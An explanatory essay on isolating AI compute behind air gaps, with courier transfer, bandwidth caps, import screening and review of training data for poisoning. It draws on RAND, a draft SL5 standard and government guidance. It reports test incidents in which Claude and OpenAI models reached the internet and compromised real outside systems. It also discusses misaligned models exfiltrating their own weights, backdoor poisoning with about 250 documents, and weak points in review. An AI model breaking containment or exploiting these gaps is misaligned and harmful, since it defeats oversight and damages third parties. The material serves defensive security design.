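# Human couriers and manual inspection as a control on data entering and leaving isolated AI compute

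## What an air gap with human transfer is, and what it is meant to stop

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside. Isolated compute is a set of AI computers, with their storage and internal network, behind such a gap. These computers are of little use unless data can go in (import) and come out (export), so authorised people, called couriers, carry it across on storage media. Before any data crosses, other people, called reviewers, examine it and decide whether to allow it.

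### One file's journey

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, follows one file through an imaginary AI company. A team in one isolated compartment has a training recipe that reaches a given level of capability with far less computation than competitors need. Dr Chen, a data researcher in another compartment, has to decide which data to collect next. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency varies with the mix of training data, but she does not need the recipe itself.

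Under the strictest rules in the study she cannot simply ask, because she does not know who works in the other compartment. Her request goes through an administrative office whose staff may see descriptive details about it but not technical content. Two researchers on the inside write a summary that leaves the recipe out, and a security officer reviews it. The summary then travels on a controlled storage medium, say a disc, to a fixed handoff point, under what the study calls a two-person rule. The more general name is two-person integrity: no one is alone with protected material or completes a protected action alone. Afterwards staff sanitise the medium. (A rewritable disc they can wipe; a write-once disc they would have to destroy.)

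Staff also document each transfer, check both the medium and its content before and after, and verify that the receiving system imported only what it should have. A common tool for the before-and-after check is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. Matching hashes are good evidence that the file that arrived is the one the officer approved, but the officer may have been wrong to approve it.

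Dr Chen's summary ends up in a second isolated compartment. A file sent to an ordinary office network could go through the same steps, but the stakes would be higher because nobody can reliably retrieve it.

Import usually adds a step, in which incoming data waits on a separate staging system until a person or a program has checked it. Data that fails the check stays in quarantine until a person decides what to do with it. In US classified practice, the person who moves files between systems of different classification is called a data transfer agent, a user specifically trained and authorised for the job.

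An alternative to the courier is a cross-domain solution, equipment that passes approved data between networks of different sensitivity and blocks the rest. It often contains a data diode, a link built to carry data in only one direction. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on connecting such networks (2019), data can enter or leave an air-gapped environment only by removable media or a cross-domain solution.

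### Four harms

**Theft of weights and research secrets** concerns data leaving the system. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would avoid paying. Weights are easier for a reviewer to notice because they are large. RAND put some frontier models at a terabyte or more, far larger than a two-page summary. But a copy at reduced numerical precision can still perform decently, and part of a model might be enough to be dangerous, so the report advises defenders to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. For a one-terabyte model, that means 100 gigabytes or less, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

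Research secrets have no bulk, and some fit into a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They are still valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. To stop such a secret at the boundary, a reviewer has to recognise the idea and know that it is secret. Inspecting discs also cannot stop an engineer from leaving with the secret in his head.

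Ordinary model outputs can also be worth stealing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, lists them among the assets to protect because an adversary can use them to distil a model (train another one to imitate it) or to reverse-engineer it. Any one output may be harmless, so the reviewer would have to notice how many have accumulated.

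**Tampered data getting in** is the threat at import. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind training data that plants a backdoor, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and code written to fool an AI system that reviews code. A reviewer would have to recognise that an innocent-looking example was planted deliberately. Automated tools can't yet do this reliably. The same draft describes robust detection as an open research problem and the best available defences as insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, but still requires screening, along with investment in research that might make it work. The threat also has an older form. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes attackers who pass malicious software into a protected network so that it can leak data back out, so a lapse at import can later lead to theft at export.

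**Unsafe or unauthorised output getting out** also concerns export, but here the danger is what the file does once outside. It might contain instructions for a weapon, or a program with a flaw that its user will not find. Unauthorised output is easier to check for, since a reviewer can compare the file with the approved request. To check for unsafe output, the reviewer has to judge whether a piece of technical work does what it is supposed to do and nothing else.

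The model itself may be a threat. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that developers should treat AI systems as a new type of insider threat, possibly misaligned, meaning that their aims differ from those of the people who built them. She thought containment could delay a superintelligent system but not hold it indefinitely. The draft standard also counts models that sabotage research or smuggle themselves out among its threats, but this first version has no measures specific to misaligned models and relies on the overlap with defences against states. Those defences do apply when a model tries to copy its own weights, because the weights are equally large whoever steals them. I expect defences built around theft to help much less against subtle sabotage of the work the model was asked to do.

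**Breach of an agreement with another state** can involve data moving in either direction. If two governments agree that certain models will stay at declared sites, the forbidden shipment could be weights going out. If they agree that certain sites will not train new models, it could be training data coming in. The reviewer would have to recognise that a file belongs to undeclared work, possibly without permission to read much of it. Verification between states is also harder because the two sides do not trust each other's reviewers.

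### What a human step adds, and what it does not

A network link is always available, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it can keep coming back, whereas a disc connects two systems only while somebody is using it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre counts the lack of a persistent connection as a benefit, along with the protected system's smaller attack surface. It also warns that passing removable media between two systems bridges the air gap, and that malware can cross on the disc.

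The second gain is that each decision is tied to a named person. In the RAND scenario, two people on the inside approve the release, and each copy carries a marker unique to its recipient. If the summary turns up at a competitor, investigators can trace it to a particular transfer, person and date. This deters people who expect to be around for the investigation, but it is less effective against someone who plans to leave the country.

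Using a courier also adds some delay, so someone can still cancel a transfer before the disc reaches the other side. Even at the middle of its five security levels, RAND wanted security staff to review sensitive actions before they took effect, and it accepted that the delay might be significant.

None of this helps anyone understand the content. In Dr Chen's case, the administrative staff who route her request are not cleared for the technical material, so they cannot judge it. The security officer may not be able to tell which sentence reveals the recipe. The two researchers who wrote the summary are best able to tell, but they are poor judges of their own good faith. A second signature from someone who cannot follow the file adds accountability and perhaps some deterrence, but does very little to detect a leak.

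Having a person carry the data also does not protect against that person being malicious. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes public examples of malicious insiders using removable media to defeat an air gap. Encryption helps if the courier does not hold the key. Two-person integrity helps against one dishonest person but much less against two who cooperate, which is why the US government's standard catalogue of security controls suggests rotating the pairs. Vetting should reduce the remaining risk, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough against a hostile state without government involvement.

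Carrying data by hand is only as safe as the checks made before and after the transfer, so it is not automatically safer than using a machine. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a transfer procedure without content filtering, detailed audit and checks on where data came from can give an attacker a foothold that a well-built cross-domain solution might have prevented.

### From classified networks to AI

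The practice comes from settings where a leak or compromise is intolerable, such as military and intelligence networks. The Australian guidance also names industrial control systems, financial services, medical equipment and aircraft electronics.

RAND brought the idea into the discussion of AI security in 2024, with a report based on the literature and on interviews with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the attacker that a system can probably withstand and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

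| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Measures that bear on isolation and transfer |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Sensitive data stays internal; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers; guarded data centres; logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through vetted software, under an output limit, or on an isolated network |
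| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | Isolated weight storage; output limits built into hardware; a time buffer for review |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights outside production use on a completely isolated network, with very strict transfer rules |

RAND said at the time that SL5 was not yet achievable. It also drew explicitly on classified practice, asking that protection at that level be equivalent to the US rules for Top Secret compartmented information. The experts disagreed sharply about the strongest attackers: some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system would ever seriously hinder the strongest ones.

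RAND's 2024 transfer rules were mostly meant to limit the quantity of data moved. At SL5, they were meant to stop even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room. The isolated-network option at SL3 barred storage devices from entering or leaving the room. A courier with a disc is an exception to that rule, and the later documents largely explain how to make the exception safe.

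Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, later urged the US government to develop the tools for SL5 before they are needed. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed air-gapped access for the most flexible kinds of work on highly sensitive material. The SL5 Task Force took up the same goal and aims to let AI companies switch to SL5 within months of deciding to. It is a cross-industry project led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, and it starts from RAND's blueprint, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

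The Task Force's draft of March 2026, version 0.1, describes an air-gapped network with the weights in separate enclaves inside it. Each enclave has a bandwidth cap, a hardware limit on how much data can leave in a given time, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues also require a staging area for all external data, human review of what automated detection quarantines, and two authorised people in the protected rooms at all times. Companies may review everything in quarantine or only a sample, depending on capacity. The draft is a specification open for comment and does not report on a working facility.

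In RAND's July 2026 follow-up, the study with Dr Chen in it, the check before release has to establish what a file reveals as well as how big it is, because the assets being protected can be tiny. That takes someone who can read and understand the file, whereas a guard who counts bytes could have done much of the 2024 task.

Whether people can do that job depends on three questions:

- What procedure should they follow, from the first request to the last log entry, and who holds which responsibility?
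- How often do they get it wrong? The miss rate is the share of forbidden items that a reviewer lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a reviewer stops.
- Can they keep pace? A model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and it can produce them far faster than anyone reads.

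## Deciding where the boundary runs and what may cross it

Designers of an isolated facility first have to decide what to put behind the air gap. If they enclose only the computers that hold the weights, few people need to work inside, but the model's answers cross the boundary all day. Enclosing a whole research organisation keeps most of the daily traffic inside, but many more rooms and people then need protection. Thiergart and colleagues draw both boundaries in their draft SL5 standard and set different rules for each.

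### Two boundaries in the SL5 draft

The outer boundary separates Red Zones from Black Zones, terms borrowed from the secure rooms where US agencies handle intelligence. A Red Zone is a hardened area where people may process or store protected information. Anything with a network path to that information must be inside a Red Zone, including researchers' terminals. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell with shielding against radio leakage, and each entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow a colleague in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. A Black Zone has no network path to the protected information and can be in the same building as a Red Zone.

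The air-gapped SL5 Network lies entirely within Red Zones, but it can cover several sites. A company could have a data centre in one state and an office in San Francisco on the same network, joined by a link with two encryption devices in series. The devices must come from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Cables can therefore leave the building even though the network is called "air-gapped", and the separation between sites depends on the encryption devices working.

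The inner boundary runs around the Weight Enclaves. Only systems that need direct access to the weights belong there, such as those that train a model, run it or study its internals. They execute only tested and signed code, and nobody may write and run code on them interactively. Models' own experiments run on confined machines elsewhere on the SL5 Network. This matters because the draft is aimed mainly at companies close to automating their own AI research. Prompts and code enter an enclave over the capped link, and answers leave the same way. Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped too, although the capped link is a network connection.

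Couriers therefore have two jobs. They carry everything that crosses the outer boundary, because there is no link. At the inner boundary they carry only data too large for the cap, on encrypted media. A procedure written for taking a two-page summary off the site will be poorly suited to moving a terabyte of weights between two enclaves, and vice versa.

Each Weight Enclave must also sit in a single facility, and enclaves at different facilities may not have a direct network connection. A company that wants the same model at two sites must send the weights by courier, which is tolerable if it happens a few times a year. Training one model across two sites is much harder, because the sites must exchange updates throughout.

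Companies are increasingly linking data centres because one site cannot supply enough power and cooling, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST. Microsoft uses dedicated fibre-optic cables so that several sites can train together in near real time. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept traffic on such connections. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule may make training across sites infeasible. As an example of a different approach, which they call speculative, they describe reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which couriers carry each day's updates between sites.

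The SL5 draft is preliminary and limited to measures that companies have to plan years ahead. Besides the uncertainty about vetting staff and detecting planted data, its main open question is whether any long-distance link can withstand a hostile state, even with several encryption devices in series. If none can, large transfers will need physical media and training across sites may have to stop. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open:

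- the value of the bandwidth cap;
- whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building;
- how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that Red Zones share;
- whether certification by a company's own security chief, which the draft allows, gives meaningful assurance.

A designer who copies the layout today has to decide all of these for their own site. Guo and Tomlinson, whose document is also a draft, found no established standards specifically for AI data centre security.

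### Listing what crosses

Once the boundary is on the floor plan, the next step is to list everything that crosses it in an ordinary month. Starting from the physical connections is safer than starting from the official network diagram. Guo and Tomlinson describe an easily missed connection through a small management processor on the server's motherboard, which administrators use to monitor, restart and update the machine remotely. The processor works independently of the operating system and has its own network, so a boundary drawn only around the main network leaves it out. Power and cooling control systems need the same attention.

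Designers then need to record each flow's direction, size, frequency and worst possible consequence. The sizes and frequencies below are rough guesses for a facility that trains and runs a one-terabyte model, and designers should replace them with their own figures.

| Flow | Direction | Size and frequency | Worst consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | In | Terabytes or more, in occasional batches | A planted backdoor in the next model |
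| Code | In | Kilobytes to megabytes, many times a day | Hostile code running beside the weights |
| Software and firmware updates | In | Megabytes to gigabytes, monthly, plus urgent fixes | Lasting control of the machines |
| Prompts | In | Kilobytes, continuously | Instructions that turn the model against its operator |
| Answers | Out | Kilobytes each, continuously | A research secret or a weapon design leaves |
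| Logs | Out, if monitoring staff work outside | Gigabytes a day | Prompts and answers leave in bulk |
| Weights | In or out | A terabyte, a few times a year | Someone else has the model |
| Spare parts | In, with failed parts going out | Daily | A tampered part comes in, or a drive leaves with data on it |

Spare parts are on the list because hardware in AI data centres fails often. Guo and Tomlinson estimate that the largest sites have hardware failures daily and sometimes hourly. Technicians will therefore carry objects across the boundary every day even if the facility never exports a file, and a failed drive can hold data like any other storage medium. Firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware, deserves its high rating because it runs beneath the operating system, so malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation.

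Security staff want a copy of the logs that an intruder inside the boundary cannot alter, which is a reason to export them. But useful logs record what people asked and what the model answered, so exporting them may expose most of what the boundary is meant to protect. Putting the monitoring team in a Red Zone avoids this problem but requires more cleared staff and secure floor space.

Designers should base the care a flow gets more on its worst possible consequence than on its size. People can handle a flow that is dangerous but rare, such as a shipment of weights. Code and answers are harder because they are dangerous and cross constantly, so requiring human approval of each item would either stop the work or become a formality. It is often better to move the boundary so that the flow no longer crosses it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing this at the inner boundary by placing systems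 that need a lot of data inside the enclave. They also suggest processing outputs there before release.

Designers can also shorten the list by allowing fewer formats. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) explains that confidence in a check falls as the data becomes more complex. A plain text file is much easier to check than a presentation with other files embedded in it. If researchers can work with plain text and simple tables, the facility can refuse all other formats.

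### Four ways to carry a flow

The available routes are a courier, a data diode, a cross-domain solution and a capped link. Only the courier preserves a strict air gap, because the other three are permanent connections.

| Route | What it controls by itself | Main weakness | Flows it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | When the two systems are in contact, and who makes the transfer | Slow, and one drive can hold a whole model | Weights, bulk training data, spare parts, occasional exports |
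| Data diode | The direction of travel | Harmful content passes as easily as good content | Regular imports, such as updates |
| Cross-domain solution | Format, content, source and volume | Expensive, complex, and dependent on predictable data | Frequent files in a few known formats, such as code |
| Capped link | The amount per second | A small secret passes easily | Prompts and answers |

A diode is attractive because it physically enforces one-way flow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), part of the country's current security manual, recommends diodes for one-way connections because an attacker who breaks in through one cannot easily use the same path to steal data. But a diode does not inspect data, so a poisoned dataset can pass through an inward diode and a secret can pass through an outward one. A diode also cannot carry replies, so the sender needs another route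 to confirm that a file arrived undamaged.

A cross-domain solution adds the inspection. It converts files into standard formats, checks them against a description of the expected data, and can raise an alarm when volumes look wrong. For secret and top secret networks, the Australian manual requires separate inward and outward paths, each with independent checks. The equipment is expensive, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that running costs are likely to be well above those of other systems of similar scale, partly because the equipment needs cleared specialists and a secure supply chain. The filters can reduce how much data leaves hidden inside permitted files, but they cannot rule it out.

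A facility that moves data on discs still has to do this work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) covers manual transfers as well as transfers through gateways and cross-domain solutions. A courier service with proper filtering needs much of the same checking software as a cross-domain solution and some of the same specialists, plus the couriers. Avoiding a cross-domain solution may therefore save less than it first appears, at least for busy flows.

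The US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs networks for the Pentagon, stopped using discs for one such flow. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, reported that moving data between unclassified and classified systems had for years often meant burning CDs by hand, which he called cumbersome. In June 2025 the agency announced approval for a cross-domain solution from Amazon Web Services. It connects the unclassified and classified sides of the agency's "software factory", the platform its developers use to build and release programs.

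The case is good evidence that manual transfer becomes a burden when developers need it regularly, even in an organisation with long experience of it. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because Mohseni was announcing a service to potential customers and gave no figures for time saved, errors or leaks before and after the change. Software is also well suited to automation, since it arrives often and in formats that a program can check. A company could reasonably follow DISA in automating transfers of code and updates and still send weights by courier.

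The routes can also be used together. Guo and Tomlinson suggest rate limits on the gateways into and out of some high-security AI data centres. For answers leaving an enclave, a rate limit could restrict the loss from a mistake while a filter or a reviewer checks the content.

### What a bandwidth cap protects

Because weights are so much larger than text, a link can be fast enough for answers and still far too slow for the model. The time to move a file is its size divided by the rate of the link:

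- One terabyte is 10¹² bytes. At 1 megabyte (10⁶ bytes) per second it takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.
- At 10 kilobytes (10⁴ bytes) per second it takes 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years.
- If a token takes up 4 bytes, 10 kilobytes per second still carries about 2,500 tokens a second, or 216 million a day.

Hardware enforces the limit, so it holds even if nobody notices the theft. This is an advantage over guards and filters, which can stop only the attempts they detect.

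The calculation should start from the smallest copy worth stealing, and RAND's advice was to assume that this is at least ten times smaller than the model in memory. That changes the answer considerably:

| Cap | 1 TB | 100 GB | Text carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 1.2 days | 250,000 tokens a second |
| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | 116 days | 2,500 tokens a second |
| 1 kB/s | 32 years | 3.2 years | 250 tokens a second |

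At 10 kilobytes per second, a compressed copy could leave in under four months, when the model may still be valuable. A company that wants to protect the compressed copy for three years has to limit output to 250 tokens a second. If several enclaves hold the same model, the relevant rate is the total across all their outbound links.

Thiergart and colleagues state that this approach assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross, and that a facility where this is false needs other controls. The assumption could become false in the kind of company they have in mind. Suppose automated researchers together write a million tokens a second, and all of it has to leave the enclave. The link would need to carry 4 megabytes per second, enough to move a terabyte out in less than three days. The company would have to keep most of the text inside or stop relying on the cap as its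 main defence.

Couriers can move data in bulk, which the cap on the link is meant to prevent. A one-terabyte drive carries as much in one trip as the 10-kilobyte-per-second link carries in 3.2 years. If couriers made that trip every day, as they might under the speculative training scheme, they would average 11.6 megabytes per second, more than a thousand times the cap. Once the link is capped, approved shipments become the easier way to get weights out, so a large share of the security effort should go into controlling them.

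None of this protects a research insight. An insight that fits into 100 words is about 133 tokens, or roughly 530 bytes, and the 10-kilobyte-per-second link carries it in about a twentieth of a second. To stretch the transfer to a full day, the company would have to slow the link to about 0.006 bytes per second, which would make it useless for any other purpose.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain why insights are hard to put behind any boundary. Weights can stay on a few secured servers, but an insight also exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories. They identified 44 ways an adversary might obtain one. The experts they consulted rated espionage through people, and exploiting weaknesses in staffing and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. RAND's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so fewer people know the whole idea and fewer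 machines hold it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use separate security levels for weights and insights, and accept that a company may want level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. It makes sense to choose these levels before construction starts. A facility meant only to keep weights in can rely heavily on the cap and on strict control of drives. One that must also keep ideas in needs expert reviewers, and the company has to restrict what its researchers discuss outside. The two aims overlap a little, because a thief who gets the weights can learn some of the methods behind them.

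### Testing whether the isolation is real

In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that their models had reached real systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. The incidents show how wrong a company can be about its boundary. They were not failures of an air gap, because the environments relied on software controls and configuration, and in each case there was a network path to the internet.

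Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model got onto the internet from a test environment run by another company, and then into the systems of three organisations. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reported that the cases involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The models had been told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the connection live.

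A fourth case, from January 2026, came to light later. Anthropic (2026) explained in a follow-up assessment that its first search covered only the runs in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and so missed others that also had it. Staff found those in August while gathering records for METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models. The company had wrongly assumed that its list of connected environments was complete. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, testers had given the model internet access deliberately, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so that incident is a different kind of case.

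OpenAI had isolation controls, but they failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation exploited weaknesses in infrastructure that the test environment shared with other systems, gained internet access, and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The isolation relied on the assumption that this shared infrastructure would contain the models.

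Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the 27 June decision. Anyone designing a boundary would want an independent account of that decision in particular, because the alert gave people a chance to intervene before the breach.

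The Anthropic figures also show why watching a model's behaviour is a poor test of isolation. If six runs in 141,006 went wrong, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 4 per cent chance of including one of them. A direct attempt to connect to the internet from the same environment would probably have found the open connection at once. A facility can check its boundary directly in six steps:

1. Trace every cable, radio and management port by hand, and compare the result with the list of flows. Someone who did not build the system should do this.
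2. From inside, with the same software and permissions that a model will have, try to reach an outside machine that the testers control. Watch for traffic at the outside machine as well.
3. Repeat the attempt from every shared service that the isolated machines use, such as storage or a software library.
4. Send a file of random data through the capped link and time it. At 10 kilobytes per second, 100 megabytes should take about 2.8 hours. If it arrives sooner, the cap is not working.
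5. Switch off each filter and encryption device in turn, and confirm that traffic stops.
6. Trigger a realistic alert without warning the staff on duty, and record who has the authority to halt the work and how long it takes them.

In its manual, the Australian Signals Directorate requires tests of gateways after every configuration change and at least every six months, as well as an outside security assessment at least every two years. Thiergart and colleagues also call for tests of whether data can get out, but let each organisation decide how often to run them. AI companies may rebuild a test environment many times between scheduled inspections, so the test after every change is probably more important for them.

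A passed test shows only that the testers found no way out, and a capable model may find one they missed. This is the best argument for a physical gap, because a person can verify that a cable is absent, but usually no one can verify that complicated shared software has no exploitable flaw.

The measures that followed the OpenAI incident mostly strengthen the software side. OpenAI's technical report (2026) lists network and access protections across its research systems, confined execution with layered defences, regular automated security testing, better monitoring and alerts, and a centralised incident response process. The automated testing and the incident response process address weaknesses that became apparent over the summer. But these measures do not amount to an air gap, because a company can adopt all of them and still keep its research network connected to the internet.

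## Bringing data in

Suppose an isolated facility wants to fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset). It has ordered 100,000 examples from an outside contractor, and they arrive on a disc. Three documents together cover most of what should happen next: the Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026); *Data Transfers* (2025) from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB; and the draft SL5 standard.

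### The import procedure

1. A researcher requests the data and gives a reason. GCSB requires agencies to train staff in the authorisations they need before a transfer. Neither agency's transfer rules ask for a written justification, but the Australian Signals Directorate wants the log to record why each transfer happened, and it is easiest to find that out beforehand. The request should also name the expected source, format and size, so that staff can compare the delivery with it.

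2. Staff receive the disc in a staging area. Thiergart and colleagues require this area to be physically separate from the internal systems, with no way to move data onward that skips the screening.

3. Staff check the hash and the digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The contractor should send the hash separately, because anyone who swaps the file could also swap a hash on the same disc. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025) advises agencies to drop or quarantine content that fails such a check.

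4. Programs scan for malicious software and for active content, such as macros that run when someone opens a document. They also check that each file is really of the type its name suggests, that its fields hold permitted values, and that nothing unexpected is embedded in it. GCSB recommends using several antivirus engines, unpacking archives, decrypting encrypted files, and blocking whatever the programs cannot inspect.

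5. Staff convert the files to simpler formats, for example a spreadsheet to plain comma-separated values or a PDF to plain text. According to GCSB's *Data Import and Export* (2025), conversion can destroy most malicious active content. It also changes the file, so staff need to compute a new hash afterwards.

6. Anything that fails a check goes into quarantine.

7. A person decides whether to release or reject the quarantined data. GCSB requires this to be a designated, trusted person other than the originator, so the researcher who wants the dataset should not be the one to release it. The agency considers manual inspection particularly important for images, multimedia and other content-rich files, where automated checks could miss something.

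8. A courier carries the approved files across on a clean medium, under the facility's custody rules, and staff on the inside compare the hash again.

9. Staff log who authorised the transfer, what moved, from where and to where, when, why and how. Somebody then has to read the log. The Australian Signals Directorate requires a partial check at least monthly, and a full one for secret and top secret systems. The Australian Signals Directorate kept these intervals in its September 2026 edition.

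GCSB wrote its filtering and conversion rules for network gateways, but the same programs can run on a staging computer with a disc drive. In December 2022, Australia withdrew its requirement for format checks on manual imports to secret and top secret systems, according to *ISM-0658*, an entry in ismcontrol.pages.dev's unofficial history of the Australian rules. New Zealand still requires these checks. An AI facility should probably keep them, since training data usually comes in a regular structure that a program can check easily.

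Software does not fit this procedure well. GCSB requires agencies to block all executable files and active content from entering classified systems, but a company that imports code many times a day cannot do that. Converting the software does not work either, because changing a signed file invalidates its signature. The practical solution is to have two processes, one in which staff convert data and another in which software stays exactly as its supplier signed it.

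For code that has to run beside the weights, Thiergart and colleagues also require the AI chips to verify a signature before running anything. Code for the confined experiments elsewhere on the SL5 Network does not need full human review.

Under these rules, a file can get in without anyone having read it, because both government agencies require a human to review the content of imports only when an automated check fails. That is reasonable for malware, since a person looking through a file is unlikely to spot what several scanners missed, but it is much less clear that it is reasonable for training data.

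### Malware on removable media

Malware has repeatedly crossed air gaps on removable media. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and investigators generally believe that Stuxnet reached them by USB drive. In 2021 the security company ESET surveyed 17 toolkits built to attack air-gapped networks and found that all of them relied on USB drives. In 2024 ESET reported that a group it calls GoldenJackal had reached air-gapped systems at a European government organisation.

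These are only the attacks that somebody discovered. They show that the route works against well-protected targets, but not how often import checks stop an attempt, because successful checks are rarely reported.

Scanners are best at recognising malware that somebody has already analysed, but a hostile state can write new malware. Measures that do not depend on recognising malware, such as converting files and refusing unneeded file types, are therefore particularly valuable.

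The choice of medium also helps. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) requires staff to sanitise media before first use, because even new media can contain malicious code. It also strongly encourages write-once media for transfers between systems in different security domains. Nobody can add data to a used write-once disc on the protected side and carry it back out.

### The SL5 rules for poisoned data

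A poisoned training example can pass every check designed for malware, because the harm comes from what a model learns from it. For example, converting a document to plain text removes macros, but a poisoned training example may already be plain text.

The Australian manual has begun to address this. Its December 2025 edition added requirements on training data integrity and data validation, according to *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* in the trade publication IDM. The SL5 draft is more specific about what happens at the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues treat poisoned data as a form of malicious code and set three rules for it, numbered after the US government's catalogue of security controls, in which AC stands for access control.

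AC-4 is the basic rule: external data may leave the staging area for internal systems only after it passes the screening.

Under AC-4(15), the screening should look for attempts at poisoning, attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions, and inputs altered so that a model misreads them. The control applies to anything a model might take in, including prompts, configuration files, images, audio and video. Each company sets its own alarm thresholds, which should be stricter for high-risk material such as training data and infrastructure code.

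AC-4(9) requires a person to review data that the automated system flags as potentially malicious, cannot clearly classify, or fails to process. If the company has people review only a sample of the quarantined data, the sample must be large enough to validate the system's detection.

The draft is not entirely consistent about human review. Its overview says data stays isolated until it has completed both automated detection and human review, which could mean that a person reviews every import. AC-4(9) requires much less review than that. A designer should plan around AC-4(9), because it sets the actual conditions for review and because people can't read all of a large training set.

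A bigger problem is that reviewers who sample from quarantine learn nothing about the poison that the detector let through, because none of it is there. If they read 500 flagged documents and find 490 harmless, they learn that the detector raises a lot of false alarms. Thiergart and colleagues hope that reviewers will discover attack patterns the automated system does not yet know, but reviewers can find these only in documents that the system flagged for some other reason.

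To estimate how much poisoned data got through, the company would have to read some of the data that passed, or run seeded tests, which place known poisoned items among the real ones. AC-4(9) requires neither. Seeded tests are cheaper, but they only measure how well the check catches the kinds of poison the testers thought of.

This gap would be less serious if the detector were reliable, but the drafters concede that robust detection is unsolved and leave open how to test or certify a detector.

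They do require companies to record which version of the detector screened which data, so that staff can rescan it for missed poison when detection improves significantly. A model may already have trained on the poisoned data by then, but a company with good records could work out which models did and decide whether to withdraw them.

### What reading a sample can find

Whether people could find poisoned documents by reading a random sample depends mainly on how many there are. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available figure. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

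The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the text in the largest models' training data.

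Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents instead. The same was true for a second backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German, and for fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

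The evidence for a near-constant number of documents is strong within the range the researchers tested, but weaker as a guide to real attacks on leading models. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies apply before release. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and they leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. A designer can reasonably use 250 as a planning figure, but it is not a guaranteed minimum.

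If a share p of the items is bad, a randomly chosen item is harmless with probability 1 − p. All k items in a random sample are harmless with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one hit is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

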